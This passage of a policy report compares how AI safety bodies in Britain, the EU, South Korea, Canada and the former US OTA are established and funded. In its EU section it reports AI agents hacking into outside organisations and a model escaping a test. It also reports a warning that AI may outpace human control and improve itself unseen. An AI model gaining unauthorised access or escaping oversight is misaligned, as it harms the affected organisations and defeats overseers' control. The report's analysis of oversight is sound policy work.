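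The institute's two directors then gave the prime minister a more serious warning in a letter of 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that developers already use their own models to build the next ones, and that signs of AI systems improving themselves without people might appear only after the process had begun.

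None of these accounts mentions a request for a statute or for powers over companies, and Burnham's response included neither. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

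The institute's position let the letter reach the prime minister directly, and he had it published the next day because he wanted the public to see it. Five months earlier, the US administration had stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments. A future prime minister could legally do the same to the institute, which has no statutory duty to publish. An act could create that duty and require regular reports to Parliament, which would give committees such as Byrne's a firmer basis for demanding answers.

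Ministers can also keep adding to the institute's work. Since October they have asked it to help plan for incidents involving AI agents and to prepare international standards for the G20, and they have offered its expertise to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support Britain's private testing firms too. They say this would need a political decision to widen its mandate, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff. A statute could name model testing as the institute's main duty, but ministers could still set priorities through its budget.

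### The case for staying informal

Supporters of the present arrangement can point to its quick start. The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 and had a working institute by November. The AI bill that Labour promised in 2024 has still not reached Parliament. If Sunak had waited for legislation, Britain might have had no institute when the models of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

They can also argue that developers are more open with a body that cannot fine them. An engineer who finds a weakness in an unreleased model may hesitate to show it to a regulator, because the company could face an order or a penalty. The institute offers advice instead, and strict non-disclosure agreements bind its staff. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. In May 2026, The Star's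 *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described its work as a blueprint for other governments.

This record is good evidence that a voluntary body can do useful work, but it doesn't show as clearly that informality was the reason. The US centre works just as informally, yet it had much less influence on its government in 2026. Money, staff and the support of successive prime ministers probably explain more of the difference.

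The argument about trust also applies mainly to enforcement powers. Parliament could establish the institute by law, protect its director and its right to publish, and still leave companies free to refuse a test. It could then give any power to punish companies to a separate regulator, with rules on what the institute may share with it. Sunak, who created the institute without a statute, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but under voluntary testing they still decide whether to allow outside tests.

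Legislation would also carry risks. A bill would take up parliamentary time and let companies and their critics reopen questions that ministers have so far settled privately. A 2023 act that defined the institute's work as the study of foundation models might have been a poor fit for the AI agents of 2026. A short act setting out a general duty to test advanced AI would be less likely to become outdated.

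### How the Office for Budget Responsibility gained a statute

Britain has already given one body of this kind a statutory basis within a year of creating it. In May 2010 the new chancellor, George Osborne, created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to produce the official forecasts for the economy and public finances. Governments had made these forecasts themselves, and critics suspected the forecasts were too optimistic. The OBR began as a small interim team in the Treasury, without an act of its own, and produced a forecast for Osborne's emergency Budget that June.

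The office's independence soon came into question, partly because it worked inside the department whose plans it was judging. That summer it published employment forecasts earlier than planned, just before the prime minister faced questions on the subject in the Commons, and opponents accused it of helping the government. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 then established the office in law. The act requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year, gives it a right to the government information it needs and lets it make its own judgements. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its leaders.

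The AI Security Institute could follow the same route, since Parliament can still legislate for a body that was set up administratively. The OBR's powers of access would be harder to copy, because the OBR needs information from British government departments, which have to obey an act of Parliament, while the institute needs models from companies that are mostly American.

The OBR's 2011 statute also had a gap, which allowed Liz Truss's government to announce large tax cuts in September 2022 without asking the office for a forecast. Parliament closed the gap in 2024 with a law that requires an independent assessment before major tax and spending measures and lets the office produce one without a Treasury request.

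## The EU AI Office: permanent powers and seven-year budgets

The European AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has legal powers that the US centre and the UK institute lack. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its powers come from the AI Act, a permanent law, but the Commission created the office by its own decision and can reorganise it the same way.

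### A decision and a law

The European Commission set up the office before the AI Act was final. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect that February, more than five months before the Act entered into force. The decision places the office inside the department for digital policy, under its annual management plan. It also specifies that the office is not a "European Office" under EU financial rules. Bodies in that category, such as the EU's Publications Office, have their own annex in the budget.

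Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, but this does not affect the Commission's "powers of organisation". The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*, describes the office as a "function" of the Commission, and the Act treats references to the office as references to the Commission.

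A future Commission could therefore move the office, split it up, rename it or replace its head without anyone else's approval. The legal duties would pass to whichever officials took over the work. The 2024 Decision allows the Commission to revise it once the AI Act is law. To remove the powers, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to pass an amending law. They can do so only if the Commission proposes one, so the Commission can block the Act's repeal or start the process of weakening it.

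The Commission could reduce the number of models under the strictest supervision without a full legislative process, by raising a threshold in the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the strictest rules, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold by a delegated act, a type of secondary rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

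| What might change | Where the rule is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The office's location, structure and head | The 2024 Decision and internal staffing decisions | The Commission alone |
| Powers over general-purpose models | The AI Act | Parliament and the Council, if the Commission proposes it |
| The computing threshold for systemic risk | The AI Act, with power to adjust it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
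| The number of staff | The annual budget and the Commission's allocation of posts | The Commission, within the total that Parliament and the Council approve |

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new general-purpose models have had to follow the AI Act's rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order a company to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

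Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Commission can also interview a company's staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). If the Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

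The office first used these powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

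Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, notes that the office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The Commission can still fine a company whose answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of the model.

Some of the requests concerned the summer's hacking incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. The office had first reviewed documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. A testing body that relies on voluntary cooperation would have had to keep asking.

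The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. None of these accounts reports that the Commission has fined a developer or restricted a model under the AI Act.

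It may be hard to go further in the OpenAI case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites the New York Times in pointing out that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The exemption should matter less if the model was already on sale in Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two OpenAI models involved as Sol, the company's flagship, so the Commission may have an argument that the Act covers that model. Its case would be weaker against a company whose unreleased model escaped.

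### A permanent law reopened after two years

The AI Act has no end date, but the EU substantially amended it less than two years after it entered into force. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it postponed. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

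The Omnibus justifies the delay on the grounds that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, because standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies would use to comply and member states were late in setting up their own authorities. Uuk's summary of the New York Times report adds that fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 paid for compliance before they needed to, while those that waited gained sixteen months. Gersen's concern about temporary laws is that companies will underinvest if they expect a law to lapse. That concern can therefore apply to a permanent law too, if companies expect a postponement.

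The Omnibus weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had been obliged to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Omnibus reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such knowledge. An online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says that the law rolled back nothing that already applied, which is slightly too generous.

Other changes made the law stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, and it now also supervises systems whose model was developed by another company in the same group. A developer therefore cannot avoid the office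 by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. The office's authority also extends to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

National authorities keep some of this work. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for AI in regulated products, law enforcement, border management and the courts, and for some financial institutions. Even so, the negotiations gave the office more to supervise, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The companies and governments that wanted less regulation had mostly focused on the high-risk rules, which affect far more businesses.

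Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. A wider review is due by August 2029 and every four years after that, and must consider whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. These reviews give lawmakers some of the information that a sunset clause would, without the risk that the law lapses, because the Act stays in force even if the Commission reports late. However, the Commission is evaluating an office it runs, and neither Parliament nor the Council has to act on its reports.

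### Where the money comes from

The 2024 Decision funds the office from three sources and sets no amount for any of them. Permanent officials fill posts that the digital department already had or could redeploy. The department pays for contract staff from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. The office's other spending comes from the part of that programme reserved for AI.

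Digital Europe runs from 2021 to 2027, but the EU can shift money within a seven-year programme, and it did so in 2023. The programme originally had about €2.06 billion for AI. A few months before the office existed, the Chips Act, a law to support semiconductor manufacturing, cut this by nearly a fifth, to about €1.66 billion, to help pay for its own measures. Most of the AI money goes to projects across Europe, so the cut did not shrink the office in proportion, but the law does not guarantee the office any amount within the programme.

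The Commission's budget proposal for 2028 to 2034, published in July 2025, would merge Digital Europe into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund. The fund would have roughly €51 billion for digital technology, including computing and chips as well as AI, but the AI Office would not automatically receive more money. The Commission would also have to rewrite the financing article of its 2024 Decision, which names Digital Europe, because that programme would no longer exist.

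A late budget agreement would do less damage in the EU than in Washington. If the member states have not agreed on new spending ceilings by the end of 2027, the EU treaties extend the 2027 ceilings. If the annual budget is late, the Commission can generally spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. Under these rules the office could keep paying its staff, though it would struggle to expand. But Digital Europe has its own legal basis, which covers only the years to 2027, so lawmakers would still have to provide for its successor.

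The Omnibus's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, say the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. The same sentence makes this subject to the next seven-year budget and the annual budget procedure. Recitals create no binding duties on their own, so this one resembles an American authorisation of appropriations that specifies no sum.

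### Staff and pay

In 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff. It now has about 145, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The unit that supervises the most advanced models is much smaller, and most of the staff work on other subjects, such as research funding and support for companies that use AI.

Counts of that unit's staff differ slightly. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated about 35 people, Stan reported 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gave 37. By late September the New York Times put the number at about 40. AP reported that the office was gaining "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies, but this may refer to the existing unit, which had already spent two years preparing for enforcement.

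Touzet thinks the work will probably need more than 150 people. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) from the Czech business site AI Founders. To grow from 40 to 160, the unit would have to add about 30 people a year for four years, on top of replacing those who leave. AI Founders expects the present team to act mainly on complaints because it is too small to check companies systematically.

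Recruitment has been slow. Dagens PS largely blames the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match what AI companies offer. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole office, ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

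The office is also limited in the job security it can offer. Permanent EU officials have very secure jobs, but they usually have to pass a long recruitment competition first. Contract staff are quicker to hire, but the Commission can generally keep them for no more than six years. A specialist who joined on such a contract in 2024 would have to leave or win another kind of post by 2030, the year in which the think tanks want the unit to reach full size. Lawmakers asked for permanent personnel in the recital, which suggests that they saw this as a weakness.

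### The fee on large platforms

The Commission also funds digital supervision through fees. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, it charges a yearly fee to very large platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates the cost of supervision and divides it among the services, mainly by number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income.

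Proceeds from the fee go to supervision under the DSA and can pay for extra contract staff, so the enforcement team does not depend entirely on the general budget. The fee raised about €45 million for 2023. If each AI specialist cost €150,000 a year with overheads, a unit of 160 would cost €24 million, just over half of the 2023 fee revenue.

Meta and TikTok challenged the way the Commission set the fee, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the decisions that fixed their 2023 fees. For two years, the Commission had set out its method for counting users in individual fee decisions, but the DSA required it to use a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block. The court did not object to the fee itself. It kept the annulled decisions in effect temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, which meant that Meta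 and TikTok did not get immediate refunds.

A similar fee on AI models would need a new law, since the AI Act as adopted has no general supervisory fee. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus, from November 2025, included a much narrower charge that would have made providers of certain high-risk systems pay for tests before launch. This charge would have covered the cost of each test, but not the office's routine monitoring of general-purpose models.

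Lawmakers who wanted a general fee would need to change the DSA's formula, because its cap exempts platforms that make no profit. AI developers can spend billions on training while making losses, so the companies whose models need the most supervision might contribute the least. Meta has similarly complained that, under the existing fee, profitable companies cover the cost of supervising large loss-making ones. A charge based on turnover or on the computing used in training would avoid this problem, although companies would probably dispute how the Commission measured either.

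OpenAI already comes under both laws. According to Uuk, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA. The Commission can therefore charge OpenAI the DSA fee, but that money pays for supervising ChatGPT as a search service, not for evaluating the model behind it.

### How much the permanent powers count

If permanent powers make a supervisor credible, developers should cooperate with it before it forces them to. Some evidence suggests they do. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission about their hacking incidents before these became public. The enforcement powers had not yet begun, though developers of the most advanced models already had a legal duty to report serious incidents. The companies probably lost little by telling the Commission early, because both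 were about to publish the information anyway.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. It still has to comply with the Act, and the AI Office can demand evidence that it does.

The 30 or more companies without training-data summaries are evidence on the other side. The law has no end date, and its duty to publish these summaries had applied to new models for a year, but the companies had apparently not published them. Some may have doubted that the Act covered them. Still, the permanent duty seems to have had little effect on this group until someone could enforce it.

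The size of the office's team also affects how strongly the threat of a fine deters developers. Suppose a developer faces a maximum fine of €600 million, and the office has a 5 per cent chance of discovering a serious breach and imposing that fine. The expected cost is 0.05 × €600 million, or €30 million, which may be less than the cost of delaying a major release. If a larger team raised the chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost would be €120 million. These probabilities are invented, but the example illustrates how hiring can raise the expected penalty without any change in the law.

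The office also needs its own means of checking what companies report. In September the Commission was still building secure facilities for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Around the time enforcement began in August, it appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be the cheapest way for a small team to learn what happens inside a company.

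Political pressure can weaken enforcement even when the law stays the same. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), fears that the Trump administration will treat action under the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission accepted that risk in July, when it imposed penalties totalling €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But in late September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, partly because other countries might not follow. Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

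Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission against putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. The unit has about 40 people, so investigating this year's incidents thoroughly would take time from work on manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the Act also requires developers to address.

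The AI Office's powers over a model depend largely on whether the company offers it in the EU, so a developer can also avoid some of those powers by keeping the model out. The office might therefore have been no more able than the UK institute to demand Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

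## South Korea and Canada: an institute named in law and one funded for five years

South Korea and Canada each opened an AI safety institute in November 2024. South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, then named the Korean institute in a law with no end date. The Canadian institute has no law of its own, but the government announced five years of funding for it. Unlike the EU's AI Office, neither institute can demand a model from its developer.

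### What the Korean law guarantees

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. By then, the Korean institute had worked for about fourteen months without a law in force to support it.

Article 12 of the Act permits the science minister to operate a safety institute but does not require it. The wording is that the minister "may operate" one (*unyeonghal su itda* in Korean), so a minister could close it without asking the Assembly. Summaries of the Act tend to overstate what it guarantees. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says in its introduction that the law "establishes" an institute. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the Act "called for" the minister to establish, designate or operate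 one.

Article 12 lists the institute's tasks, which are analysing risks, researching policy, evaluation methods and technical standards, cooperating with other countries, and supporting the safety duties that the Act places on developers. A minister who keeps the institute open would find it hard to drop these subjects altogether, whereas a US Commerce Secretary can drop them from the US centre's work. H.R. 9363 would give the US centre firmer protection, but only for five years, while the Korean article has no expiry date.

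The Act also permits, but does not require, the government to contribute to the institute's costs within the limits of the budget. A presidential decree, which the government can change without the Assembly's approval, governs how the institute operates.

Legislators have already revised the Act. The official index from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which covers the version promulgated two days before the law took effect, still lists Article 12 as "AI Safety Institute". The part of the Act on developing technology and industry now includes articles on AI research institutes, which could compete with the safety institute for specialists and money.

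The minister, not the institute, holds the enforcement powers. *The Law of Stop (2026)*, a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, explains that under Article 40 the minister can demand data from a company or send officials to investigate a suspected breach. A company that disobeys a resulting order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a far weaker deterrent than the EU's fines. The minister also coordinates AI policy and is responsible for operating the institute, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. If the institute found a dangerous weakness, a minister who also promotes the AI industry would decide whether to investigate.

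*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, recommended amending Article 12 to clearly authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems after deployment. The article now lists research on evaluation methods, which does not clearly include routine checks on products already in use. The institute does test models, however. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, who visited for the newspaper Electronic Times, described tests of Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action.

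### Staff and money in South Korea

The Korea AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. The safety institute has three research sections, which cover policy and international work, evaluation, and basic research. Its stated aims include helping Korean AI companies compete abroad.

At the launch, ETRI had sent eight people to the institute and planned to have 18 there by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper contrasted this with the UK institute, which had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won, or roughly $140,000. It linked the staff shortage to the decision to put the Korean institute inside ETRI.

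Almost two years later, the institute had only six people doing technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to the Korean business daily 이데일리 (*AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'*, 2026). The newspaper also reports that the institute has much less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. The three counts may be based on different definitions of an evaluator. The American one is at least plausible, since it is close to the number of specialists that the US centre's $10 million could pay for.

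The science ministry would spend 27.4 billion won, a little under $20 million, on all its AI safety and trust work under the government's 2027 budget proposal, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). This gives a rough upper limit for the institute's funding. The institute will presumably get only part of the money, because it also has to cover measures against deepfakes and assessments of AI's ethical effects.

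The proposed safety budget is 36 per cent higher than in 2026 but makes up 0.3 per cent of the ministry's budget. Spending on AI performance and infrastructure would rise by 116 per cent to 6.15 trillion won, or 224 times the safety budget, compared with 36 times in 2024. One project to buy more servers with AI chips would cost about 140 times the safety budget.

Lee Ju-hee, a legislator from the governing Democratic Party, obtained these figures from the ministry. The Assembly named the institute in law but cannot increase its funding alone. Under South Korea's constitution, the Assembly can cut the government's budget but needs the government's consent to increase any item.

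ETRI's finances are also changing. In September 2026 its president, Park Se-woong, announced that it would depend less on contract research for the government and concentrate on national missions (송, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환"*). The state is abolishing the system under which public laboratories had to win individual projects to pay for part of their researchers' time. Steadier core funding could help ETRI keep people at the safety institute for several years, if Park counts AI safety among the missions.

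The institute has survived one change of government. President Yoon Suk-yeol's administration opened it, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025. By then the Assembly had passed the Act with votes from both main parties, but the Act was not yet in force, so that shared support may have protected the institute more than Article 12 did.

### Canada's five-year programme

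Canada's institute began with a ministerial announcement on 12 November 2024. It received "an initial budget of $50 million over five years", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That sum is in Canadian dollars and averages about US$7 million a year. The institute is an administrative body inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department.

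The five-year figure is a plan, much like the British multi-year settlement, and Parliament still votes on the department's money each year. Canadian law also makes payment under every federal contract conditional on an appropriation for the year the payment is due. The government can therefore sign a three-year research agreement but cannot guarantee the third year's money.

A small office in the department oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries, while other organisations do most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, funds outside scientists under an agreement with the government. The National Research Council, the government's main research organisation, runs projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity.

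By late 2025, CIFAR had funded ten high-risk projects and two longer collaborations, and the National Research Council had started 13 projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister responsible for AI. One collaboration studies AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other tries to reduce bias against dialects in AI models. The council's projects include work on detecting deepfakes and on the risks of AI agents. The institute has also signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, as part of its work with companies on research and testing.

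The Canadian government had planned for the institute to exist alongside a law on AI companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have set rules for high-impact AI systems and let a minister order audits. A House of Commons committee was still going through the bill when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed along with other unfinished government bills. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* describes the act as having failed in committee, but the committee did not vote it down.

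The institute could carry on because neither its existence nor its funding depended on the bill. If the government had put the institute's mandate in the same bill, the institute would have had to wait for another bill. It still lost a possible partner, because a regulator with the power to order audits could have acted on its research.

If the five years began with the 2024–25 fiscal year, the programme will end in March 2029. The word "initial" leaves room for a renewal, but the government committed no money beyond the fifth year in either the launch announcement or the ministerial briefing. Canada now presents its main budget in the autumn, so if the government waited until the 2028 budget to renew the programme, researchers would have about five months' notice.

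### What each institute can plan

| | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A permanent law that permits the institute | A government decision |
| Funding | The government's annual budget | A five-year plan, with annual votes |
| Who does the research | ETRI staff | Mostly outside scientists and the National Research Council |
| When funding is next at risk | Each year's budget | Each annual vote, and probably March 2029 |

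A fixed-term programme can fund long projects at the start but only short ones near the end. If the Canadian programme ends in March 2029, a project that began on 1 December 2025 could count on 40 months of funding, compared with 28 months for one that begins on 1 December 2026 and 16 for one that begins a year later. A doctorate in Canada usually takes at least four years, so a university group can no longer promise a new student full funding from the programme. The government could prevent this by deciding on a renewal in the third year instead of the fifth.

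The Korean institute's legal basis has no end date, so it can start a five-year study at any time, but it has to secure its funding again in every annual budget. ETRI might cover a shortfall from its other funds, which would be easier for six evaluators than for a hundred.

The two arrangements also affect job security differently. People whom ETRI sends to the Korean institute would presumably keep their ETRI jobs if the minister closed the institute, which would make the move less risky for them, although ETRI could recall them for other work. In Canada, federal departments generally have to make temporary employees permanent after three years, but they can exempt posts that depend on time-limited programme money. A specialist in such a post might work at the institute for its full five years without gaining a permanent job. This would affect only the central office, because most of the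 programme's researchers work for universities or the National Research Council.

Both institutes are founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which also includes the United States, Britain and the EU. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated content. In July 2025 Canada signed a C$1 million partnership with the UK institute to fund AI alignment research. Canada also helped to test models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. In February 2026 the Korean institute held a three-day security workshop with two American research organisations, RAND and MITRE, with support from the US State Department. About 60 people from companies and government bodies attended the first day, according to ZDNet Korea's *[현장] "AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"…AI안전연구소, 미국 랜드·마이터와 전략 공조*.

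These commitments are small, and an institute can meet most of them within a few years, whether it is named in law or funded for five years. A shared testing laboratory would be harder to commit to, because partners would want to know who would pay for it in ten years' time. Canada could not show them any funding beyond the end of its programme. South Korea has a permanent law, but its partners would still have to rely on annual budgets and on a minister who could close the institute.

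The two cases are weak evidence about whether a law or a five-year funding plan works better. The Korean Act had been in force for only eight months when the institute was reported to have six evaluators, and the institute had been small from the start. ETRI's limits and the government's preference for computing infrastructure probably explain its size better than the wording of Article 12 does. In Canada, the Liberal Party has governed since before the institute opened, so no rival party has had a chance to cancel the programme.

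Both countries also depend on foreign companies for access to the most advanced models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it examined had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required model developers to undergo evaluation. Institutes with very different legal and financial arrangements share this weakness, so neither strengthening Article 12 nor giving Canada's institute a second five-year budget would remove it.

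## The US Office of Technology Assessment: a permanent law without money

South Korea's institute has a permanent legal basis but needs new money every year. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology, was in the same position. In 1995 Congress stopped funding it, and the office closed within months, although the law that created it is still in force.

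### How the office worked

Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972, partly because its members depended on the president's departments for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the departments' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The office created by the act was supposed to tell Congress early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. It described the options and their consequences but did not recommend an option.

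A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set the office's policies. Under the act, reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the board appointed the director for a six-year term but could end it early. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. The act also barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it assessed other people's evidence, whereas today's AI institutes run their own tests.

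The office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Congress capped its staff at 143 from fiscal 1985, and contractors supplied much of the specialist knowledge. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, but Congress took back $650,000 during the year.

In a dispute about explosives, OTA gave Congress a way to check manufacturers' claims. In 1980 Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers add chemical markers, called taggants, that would help the police trace a bomb. Manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and ineffective. OTA found that the markers could help investigators but that they also raised real concerns about safety and cost, according to The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad*. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted.

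### How Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, and Congress's support staff were an early target. The House did not formally appoint its half of OTA's board in the new Congress, so the senators ran the board alone during the months when the office most needed defending.

In June 1995 the House debated a spending bill for the legislative branch that ended OTA's funding. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save most of the office by moving it into the Congressional Research Service. His plan would have cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million and removed 50 of its 190 jobs (the 190 probably included contractors). The Congressional Research Service history says the amendment did not pass, but a Senate committee report from the time says the House adopted a transfer. The committee opposed any transfer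 because it thought the two organisations' methods were too different, and the final law did not include one.

President Clinton vetoed the bill on 3 October because Congress was settling its own budget before the rest of the government's, not to protect OTA. He said he would have signed the bill in other circumstances, and he signed an identical one on 19 November. In Lewis's data on agency closures, divided government made closure less likely, but it did not help OTA, which worked only for Congress.

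The new law provided $3.6 million to close the office, and the money lasted until February 1996. Dismissed staff could draw their salaries for up to 60 more days if they had not found other work. The Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings, took charge of the office's records, computers and library. He had until the end of the year to propose which other congressional agencies should get them. Counsel Stack's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* prints these instructions under the heading "Termination of Office of Technology Assessment", directly after the first section of the unrepealed 1972 act.

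OTA's opponents could shut it down without repealing the act, because it could not operate without money to pay staff. Although its mandate was permanent, a majority had to renew its funding every year, so the annual appropriation worked in practice like a one-year sunset clause.

### Complaints about the office

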